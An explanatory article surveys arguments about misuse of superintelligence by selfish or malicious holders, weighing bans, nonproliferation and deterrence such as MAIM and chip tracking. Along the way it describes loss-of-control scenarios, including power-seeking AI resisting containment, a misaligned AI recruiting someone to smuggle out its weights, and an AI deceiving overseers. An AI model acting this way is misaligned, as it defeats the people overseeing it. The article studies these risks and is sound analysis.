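# Misuse of superintelligence by selfish or malicious people, and the case for restricting its development

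## What misuse of superintelligence means

Misuse of superintelligence is the deliberate use, by a person or group, of an AI far more capable than any human to harm or dominate other people. Nobody has built such an AI yet. The fear is that an obedient superintelligence would give whoever directed it more power than any person or state has ever had, which they could use to end humanity or subjugate it permanently. Some who find this argument convincing want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Others accept the danger but draw a different conclusion, and much of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of AI and people they have in mind.

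A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in the early 2000s in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and included social skills and general wisdom along with science. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it has only one narrow skill. A large corporation doesn't qualify either, because although it can do things no individual can, it is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to speed up invention in every field. The inventions he thought likely include ways to end ageing and disease, but also weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" and fine-grained control of human mood and motivation. It therefore matters a great deal who controls a superintelligence.

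Many writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than superintelligence, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the term for an AI much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, and notes that others would call this superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses it for a weaker AI, one that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

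### Misuse and loss of control

Shah and colleagues classify the harms AI might do partly by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, the user intends the harm, as when a hacker gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, for example by giving its human overseers answers that satisfy them but that it knows are wrong.

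That definition of misuse covers only harm done against the developer's wishes. This is a natural choice for a company thinking about its customers, but it leaves out misuse by the company itself. The person best placed to abuse a superintelligence might be the chief executive of the firm that built it, or the head of a government that had taken over the firm. The term therefore needs a wider definition. A holder is any person, company or state able to direct a superintelligence, whether as user, designer, owner or thief. Misuse is a holder's deliberate use of a superintelligence against other people.

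Loss of control differs from misuse in that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a capable AI with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to contain it. The usual reason for expecting this is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with unintended goals would usually have some reason to gather them.

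People can misuse a superintelligence only if it obeys them. Suppose a general tells one to disable the army of a neighbouring country and install him as its governor. His plan works only if the system carries out the many steps involved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more generally that operators cannot use an AI to set up a dictatorship unless it is aligned with them to some degree, which depends on the circumstances.

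The standard example of loss of control is Bostrom's paperclip factory. Well-meaning programmers specify an AI's top goal incorrectly, and the AI starts turning first the earth and then parts of space into facilities for making paperclips. Nobody ordered this or profits from it. An obedient system would have stopped when the programmers told it to, and the mistake would have done little damage.

This contrast has exceptions. Someone who wants everybody dead may not need a very obedient AI, since he could release one that nobody controls and leave the killing to it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as a form of malicious use. Shah and colleagues also mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its trained parameters out of the developer's computers.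 Obedience matters most to someone who wants to rule, because he needs an AI that keeps working for him.

### Malicious and selfish actors

On 20 March 1995, five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo left bags of a toxic liquid on Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. This is the clearest real example of a malicious actor, meaning someone who wants the harm itself. An omnicidal group like this, one that wants to kill everyone, could use a superintelligence to try to do so.

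A selfish actor wants power, wealth or safety and is willing to harm others to get it, without necessarily hating them. A president might use a superintelligence to make sure that no election, court or coup could ever remove him. An executive whose company had the only superintelligence might decide that the company no longer had to answer to any government.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists groups that might want to create a malevolent AI, and most of them are either malicious or selfish. Doomsday cults are malicious. Militaries seeking dominance, governments trying to control their people and corporations seeking a monopoly are selfish. A few groups don't fit either category well, such as people so sure AI is harmless that they ignore all caution in order to prove it. They are reckless, and recklessness can do as much damage. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research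 team that publishes a biological AI system in the hope of saving lives, and so gives someone else the means to make a weapon. In that example, only the person who uses the system to make a weapon is misusing it.

The distinction affects which safeguards work. Threats and bargains can sway a selfish actor, who wants to be alive and in charge afterwards, but the prospect of retaliation does little to deter a group hoping for the apocalypse. A cult would also have to rent, steal or download a superintelligence, while a ruler or an executive might lawfully control one from the start. Measures that keep outsiders from getting the technology therefore don't prevent misuse by people who already have it.

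Malicious and selfish actors with superintelligence also tend towards different outcomes. A malicious actor could at worst cause human extinction, while a selfish one is more likely to create a permanent tyranny, ruled by a person or group that nobody can ever remove. Hendrycks and colleagues class both outcomes as existential catastrophes, meaning that humanity could not recover from them. Either kind of actor could also cause mass death short of extinction, through a failed attempt at extinction or a war for control. The societies struck by the Black Death did recover, though Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it killed 200 million people, equivalent by their reckoning to four billion today.

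Superintelligence might make a tyranny permanent, although tyrannies have so far ended because the tyrant died, the army changed sides, or a foreign power won a war. A holder with the inventions on Bostrom's list would not age, could adjust his soldiers' loyalties, and could disarm his foreign enemies. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence could deliver all this, but it would only have to deliver enough to keep him in power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that holders could also take power without open conquest, either covertly or by manipulating a population into willingly accepting them as leaders.

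### Intent alignment and value alignment

Researchers use "aligned" for two properties that lead to different behavior when someone tries to misuse an AI. An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what a particular person or group wants, whatever that is. It has value alignment if it acts on good or widely shared values, and so refuses orders that conflict with them.

If a president who has lost an election orders a superintelligence to keep him in office by any means, an intent-aligned system that answers to him would obey, perhaps by forging ballots and blackmailing judges, while a value-aligned system would refuse. Both systems are under control in the sense that neither is pursuing a goal its makers failed to foresee, and the engineers may have made no mistakes in building either one.

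Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so a system can misunderstand or bungle an order and still be aligned in this sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a narrow technical definition of this type, under which an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is moral.

A refusal does not prove value alignment. Developers already train their models to turn down harmful requests, so a chatbot that will not help a customer build a bomb may only be obeying the developer over the customer. If the developer's chief executive asked for the same help, a value-aligned system would still refuse, but one that obeys its developer above all would comply.

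Value alignment also requires somebody to choose the values. Bostrom wanted the top goal to be philanthropic, giving at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, a significant share of the benefits. He thought a superintelligence could help people work out what they really meant by such a goal. But the designers would still have to set the goal, and they might choose one that serves themselves. Successful value alignment would protect the world against later users and thieves, but not against a designer who never attempts it.

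### How the concern developed

Bostrom wrote in his essay that superintelligence could go wrong if its creators built it to serve only their own select group, or if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in setting its goals. On balance, he still favoured developing it with great care and as soon as possible. He thought someone would probably build it sooner or later, and that it could help against other threats, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism.

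Most later work dealt with the programmers' mistake. In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy complained that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a safe machine but, as far as they knew, none had dealt with how someone might design a malevolent one on purpose. Computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers to do the same, although they held back any details that would help a wrongdoer. Their paper advises an imaginary villain, and much of the advice concerns politics. He should sow doubt about the danger to prevent the creation of a global oversight board. If the major nations signed a treaty against AGI anyway, he would need only one government, preferably a small one, to stay out, and he could bribe or intimidate it. Pistono and Yampolskiy were torn over whether developers should publish their code, because secrecy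 shelters a malicious project from scrutiny, but open release lets people with less skill turn a safe product into a dangerous one.

By 2023, surveys of AI risk regularly included misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, competitive races between developers or states, accidents in organizations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. They cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery system that normally penalized toxicity and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including both known poisons and new molecules. These were only computer designs, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. But a simple change had been enough to repurpose a medical tool, which had no values that could have made it refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed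 better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.

More recently, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have linked the two dangers, arguing that many of the techniques that make an AI obedient plausibly also make it easier to misuse.

### How near it looks in December 2026

Forecasters disagree about how soon anyone could hold a superintelligence, and the disagreement widened in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, brought its dates forward sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by the independent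 evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below even. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will soon be superior in other fields, where data may be harder to collect, and that extra computing power for experiments could explain much of the speed-up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and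 when they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, a sudden seizure of the world looks less likely, but misuse is still not a remote risk, because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

### Three answers

People who take the danger seriously have proposed three different responses. The first is to ban superintelligence for everyone. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" supports this view, since it holds that continued invention will at some point make the ruin of civilization very likely unless governments gain far stronger means of preventing it. The second is nonproliferation, in which a few governments or companies hold the technology and keep it from spreading. This would rule out superintelligent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone could download, run and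 alter. The third is to build superintelligence, assume that some people will try to abuse it, and prepare defences good enough to stop them.

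## The view that nobody should hold it

The misuse case for a ban is that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it worked exactly as its makers intended. Several philosophers have supplied parts of the argument, and the strongest version combines them:

1. A superintelligence that people could control would do whatever its holders told it to do.
2. Once somebody had built one, either many people would come to hold superintelligence or only a few would.
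3. If many held it, some of them would try to use it to destroy or dominate everyone else, and sooner or later one of them would succeed.
4. If only a few held it, nobody else could stop them from taking over, and there is no person or group that others could safely trust with so much power.
5. Building a superintelligence would therefore probably lead to human extinction or permanent tyranny.
6. The benefits would not be worth that risk, and people are able to refrain from building it.
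7. Therefore, nobody should build it.

The argument does not apply to a superintelligence that nobody could control, but that exception does little to support building one. A value-aligned system is a more important exception, because it would refuse destructive orders.

### If many people held it

The best-known reason to fear many people holding superintelligence comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. No ball can be put back, because people cannot un-invent things.

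Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

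Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. The US government might have closed every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities, paid informants watch their neighbours, and anyone caught with forbidden materials might be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

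The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
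- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent would now be more than 1.2 billion people.

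Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, so no single bomber would need to be able to destroy civilization. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

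The hypothesis is about technology in general, so it does not show that superintelligence is a black ball. It may be one, because it could search the urn for its users. Someone who wanted to kill millions of people would no longer have to wait for a scientist to stumble on an easy method. They could ask for the easiest method, a list of suppliers and a plan for avoiding the police. If black balls exist, they would probably be found sooner if millions of people had a superintelligence, and some of those people would be looking for them on purpose.

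Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, also expects powerful AI to reach people who would abuse it. The paper concerns language agents, which are AI systems built around a language model, with their goals, beliefs and plans written in ordinary sentences. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had recommended this design to prevent loss of control, because people could give the agent its goals in plain words and read its reasoning. Yum argues that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. He concludes that more people will then build harmful AI, and that the design will probably do more harm than good.

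It is hard to dispute that some human intentions are harmful. Yum argues that more people would act on them, because armies, governments that want to control their own populations, and criminals all have strong incentives to do so. Until now, capable AI has been so difficult to build that mostly coding experts have done it. Even an AI's readable reasoning could help a wrongdoer. An organization that wanted a biological weapon might hold back for fear that its AI would make an error, and it would worry less if it could check the AI's plans.

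Yum also doubts that anyone could limit the technology to responsible users. Hackers steal software, and malicious insiders already have access to it. Applicants can pretend to be responsible until they get clearance, and people who really are responsible can later make mistakes or become corrupt. If he is right, many people might end up with superintelligence even if only a few had it at first.

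Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replied that Yum had made the wrong comparison. The relevant comparison is between a future with alignment and one in which AI develops at its normal rate without it. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as AI surveillance, would plausibly occur in both. Yum also leaves out loss of human control over AI, the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. This is a good objection to Yum's claim about alignment, but a much weaker one to the case for a ban, which compares building superintelligence with not building it. Supporters of a ban can strengthen their argument by adding loss of control to the list of harms.

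### From trying to succeeding

If millions of people had superintelligence, somebody would probably try something terrible, but it is less certain that anybody would succeed. Bostrom describes two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. The first gives the team one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo would be a much bigger threat. The second gives the team a biological agent that can kill billions of people after a single release. The attackers are no more numerous or skilled in this case, but only one team has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

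The result also depends heavily on each attacker's chances, so a large number of attackers does not by itself make success likely. Suppose 1,000 people try to kill everyone, and each has an independent probability *p* of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 63 percent, but if *p* is one in 100,000, it is about 1 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because the attackers would face the same defences. A vaccine that stopped one engineered virus might stop a hundred similar ones, while a weakness the defenders had missed would be open to every attacker.

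Evidence from weaker AI does not settle how much a superintelligence would help someone plan a biological attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which some groups planned an attack using only the internet while others also had a language model. The model made no significant difference to the viability of the plans. They also cite evidence from 2025 that newer models had become more useful for such work, though would-be attackers still lacked laboratory skills and equipment. A superintelligence could supply the expertise, and if it had capable robots, it might do the laboratory work as well.

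The biggest reason for doubt is that superintelligence, unlike glass and batteries, would also help defenders. If hospitals, police forces and software companies had it too, an attacker would face systems as capable as his own. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants defenders to patch software and screen orders for synthetic genes, but he thinks there are too many possible targets to protect them all (Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, 2026). The argument works only if attack is easier than defence in at least one area where a single success would be catastrophic. Engineered disease is a plausible candidate, but this is a guess about weapons and defences that nobody has invented yet.

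### If only a few held it

Keeping superintelligence away from most people would prevent many of these attacks, but everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of the people who had it. The philosopher Simon Friederich made this argument in 2023, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have since developed it. Friederich argues that if an intent-aligned AI were far more capable than any human, operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it would have more power than any current technology gives people, including nuclear weapons. An AI could be more selective than a bomb, and it might also gain the use of a nuclear arsenal by manipulating or displacing the people who control it.

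*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the US military research agency DARPA builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The superintelligence could defeat the army if the president sent troops to capture the data centres, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to give up control. Liberal democracy would continue only if the person in charge of the system allowed it.

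One reader objected that DARPA would probably hand the system over voluntarily, and that officials would likely step in before it became so powerful. The reader added that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not take over the country. People with powerful technology often do behave well. But if officials stepped in, the government would hold the system, and the same reader worried that the more than 95 percent of humanity who are not American would have no say in what followed. The comparison with Oppenheimer is also weaker than it looks, because to rule with the bomb he would have needed aircrews, soldiers and administrators, any of whom could have refused, whereas an obedient superintelligence could do their jobs.

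Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human deserves to be trusted with the power of an obedient superintelligence. Friederich argues that even if the first holders were decent people who never tried to dominate anyone and used their AI to fight poverty and climate change, power might corrupt them, and other people would eventually replace them. He concludes that the danger would last as long as the obedient AI does, whereas the danger from misalignment is greatest during the transition to advanced AI and nearly disappears once engineers learn to align it.

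Small risks add up over long periods. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 200 years without any would be about 13 percent. But the yearly risk might fall if a well-meaning first holder built stronger institutions, or replaced the obedient system with one that would refuse to serve a dictator. Friederich's argument is therefore strongest against plans that leave an obedient superintelligence under human control indefinitely.

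Legal limits on the use of superintelligence might not be enough to make such plans safe. Friederich considers letting only elected leaders use the most powerful functions, under strict rules, and compares the result to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law. If a leader broke the rules, the AI would still obey, and anyone trying to enforce the rules would have to overcome it.

### The dilemma

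Spreading superintelligence widely would make it harder for one person to dominate the rest, but some of the new holders would want mass death. Restricting it to a few carefully chosen holders would exclude most of those people but give the few more power over everyone else. The number of holders could also change, since thieves could steal a monopolist's superintelligence and spread it widely, or one of many holders could conquer the others.

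The grounds for doubting the danger depend on how many people hold superintelligence. If many do, someone will almost certainly attempt the worst misuse, but the attempt might fail. A single holder would be much more likely to succeed, but might never try.

Fear alone might push five or six rival states with superintelligence into war, even though few governments want mass death for its own sake and each might keep the others in check. Bostrom illustrates this with "safe first strike", an imaginary Cold War in which the side that attacked first could destroy the other's weapons and survive. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly predicts that if obedient AGI spreads, whoever attacks first will probably win, but that stopping the spread would be risky or bloody. In the real Cold War, missile submarines made a first strike very dangerous for the attacker, and something comparable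 might exist for AI. Friederich is doubtful, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI attack could be covert and easy to deny.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* mentions two possible ways out of the dilemma. The first depends on slow progress. If many people controlled AI at every stage, and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one, nobody would get far enough ahead to take over. The essay calls relying on this extremely risky. The second is a value-aligned superintelligence that protects people's liberties itself.

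Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why such a system is at least conceivable. Let *A* be the group whose goals the AI serves. Members of *A* can use the AI against outsiders because it gives outsiders' interests no weight. If *A* contains every being whose interests matter morally, there are no such outsiders to use it against. Misuse is therefore not an inevitable consequence of alignment. But the members of such a large group would want incompatible things.

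### Extinction or tyranny

Someone could accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still doubt that misuse would end humanity. A disaster that killed 15 percent of people would meet the hypothesis's threshold for devastation, but would leave about seven billion alive. Bostrom also defines a stricter version, which concerns extinction and other permanent ruin, but he chose the lower threshold because destruction on that scale would be bad enough to justify drastic measures.

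Misuse of superintelligence could cause extinction only if some holder wanted everyone dead, or at least did not care, had a weapon that reached people in remote places, and could not be stopped in time. Bombing hundreds of cities would not be enough, but an engineered disease might be. The people who run states and large companies are less likely to want this than somebody among millions of users, so the argument that misuse could cause extinction relies mostly on there being many holders. It therefore also relies on the doubtful assumption that someone who tried would succeed.

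A few holders could still cause extinction by going to war with one another. Misuse could also lead to loss of control. Friederich describes a scenario in which a dictator hands more and more decisions to his AI until he can no longer take them back, and the AI ends up with goals that are disastrous for humans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a "misuse catastrophe" in which some people subjugate the rest, whether or not anyone dies. Such a global tyranny requires neither a weapon that kills everyone nor a ruler who wants mass death. The harder condition is permanence, since the AI would have to keep obeying the ruler and his successors, and every rebellion and rival would have to fail. If those conditions held, a single ambitious holder would be enough to bring the tyranny about. The argument from few holders therefore supports a fear of tyranny much better than a fear of extinction.

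### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone argues for a ban mainly because of misuse, and the philosophers who supplied the premises for that argument do not themselves conclude that there should be a ban. Bostrom thinks it can make sense to give up especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. But restricting technology is only one of four ways he lists to stabilize a vulnerable world, and he sees limited promise in it. Yum considers whether his argument means avoiding language agents entirely and calls that "too rash a takeaway". Friederich discusses a prohibition but prefers an AGI that no individual controls and that serves society across generations, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts do. He later thought that development might have to slow radically for this to go well.

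In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) puts more weight on human power than most writers do. He argues that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks people who doubt that an AI would escape control are wrong to conclude that there is no existential risk. He also thinks much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* favours a pause and lists terrorism, coups and permanent dictatorships among the risks that would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

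Supporters of a halt more often argue from the risk of losing control of AI. On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon called for an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people understand AI far better. His main reason was that researchers cannot look inside an AI and tell what goals it has learned. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent on some days and at 75 percent or more on others. The host, Spencer Greenberg, said that a controllable superintelligence would worry him too, because of the power it would give whoever controlled it. Bourgon agreed but treated this as one of the problems that would remain after the safety problems were solved.

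Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, treats the two dangers more equally. His "rogue AIs" are powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, whether or not a human intended the result. However, he proposes an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI.

The politicians who want a ban combine the two concerns. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a press release from Sanders's office, describes the bill's aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The term "AI oligarchs" suggests hostility to the people likely to hold superintelligence, but the stated danger is loss of control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent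 AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The reason for a ban affects how long it should last. If the only objection to superintelligence is that nobody could control it, the ban can end when somebody learns how. Bourgon hopes that humanity will eventually build superintelligence safely. But better control would not remove the danger of misuse, and could increase it by giving selfish and malicious people a more reliable tool. Unless control is impossible in principle, a permanent ban is easier to justify by the danger of misuse than by the loss of control that its supporters usually emphasize.

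## The view that a few should hold it and keep it from others

A ban on superintelligence protects people only if everyone capable of building one obeys the ban. Many people who doubt they will want to restrict access instead. They argue that if someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway, it should be someone who will use it responsibly and keep it from terrorists and hostile states.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues along these lines in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect AI development to stop or even slow much. If one company gave up, its competitors would carry on almost as fast, and authoritarian states would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead, partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei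 has an interest in this conclusion, since his company would probably be one of the few to hold the technology.

The essay treats misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power as separate risks. Among destructive uses, Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Someone who could make and release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to kill millions doesn't have the skill. An AI that coached the loner through the work over several weeks or months would give him that skill. Anthropic therefore runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models these account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users.

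A company can filter a model's answers only while it controls the model, so this protection depends on keeping the trained parameters secret. Companies can also give different users different levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

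Supporters of restricting access to superintelligence disagree about who should have it. Some want one country to get well ahead of all the others. Others want several great powers to hold the technology and keep one another in check. Both groups would keep it from terrorists, but the first favors racing to develop it and the second opposes a race.

### Racing to be first

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a single leading country. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it for safety, for example by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule last, which is a reason to want a democracy to have it first.

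Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would be dangerous in three ways. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might provoke a war, because it would push armies to automate their decisions and leave each side unsure how strong the other was. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way spy satellites count missiles, so two countries could both go to war expecting to win. Third, humans might lose control of the AI. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race favours careless developers, and it also makes rivals less willing to work together on safety research.

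Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China to stand by while the United States builds a superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be overthrown with acceptable losses. It also requires the American government to care about a safety regime once it has won, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

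Aschenbrenner is right that a lead could give a government time for safety work. But a government that raced because it feared its rival would have the same reason not to let the rival catch up, so it might never use that time. His argument depends on the government's fear easing enough for it to slow down as it nears superintelligence.

It is also unclear whether there is a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that China is not acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race. This evidence is limited, because a secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces, but it weakens the claim that Americans have no choice. Rendall and colleagues also fear that talk of a race could start one.

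They would rather have countries share what they learn about safety, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make accidents less likely but do less to prevent misuse, because a government that learned how to make its AI reliable could also use it more reliably against its own people.

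### Several powers in check

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrict superintelligence without a race for monopoly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a moratorium that would begin once AI reached certain capabilities, because armies want those capabilities and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would be unlikely to let the project proceed without responding.

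Their alternative has three parts. Deterrence would stop great powers from trying to seize a monopoly. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Competitiveness would keep a state from falling behind economically and militarily in the meantime.

#### Deterrence

Suppose China discovers that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China may be destroyed along with everyone else, and if they keep control, China will be at their mercy. China therefore has good reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome it expects, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because AI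 projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

A state that wanted to stop a rival could escalate gradually:

1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly degrades the training of the AI, or makes the chips fail more often.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. It attacks those sites physically.
5. It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

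Putting data centres underground would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, make clear what would provoke an attack, and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots.

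If deterrence worked, it would delay superintelligence for everyone, including the United States, so in practice the strategy would resemble a temporary ban enforced by threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will want AI's benefits enough to develop better ways of checking on one another.

People disagree about whether the threats would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over an activity that looks harmless. They think a state might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. But by then the state might have very little time to act, and an attack under such pressure could easily start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

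Deterrence also fails against enemies who do not fear retaliation, such as doomsday cults. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, so they want to limit what such groups can do.

#### Nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI chips could be controlled in the way nuclear material is. A terrorist who wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and possible to track. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that have to be shipped, which makes them easier to track than ideas.

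Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record might be exempt, provided they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in. The chip could shut itself down if it had been smuggled abroad or if its permission to run was not regularly renewed.

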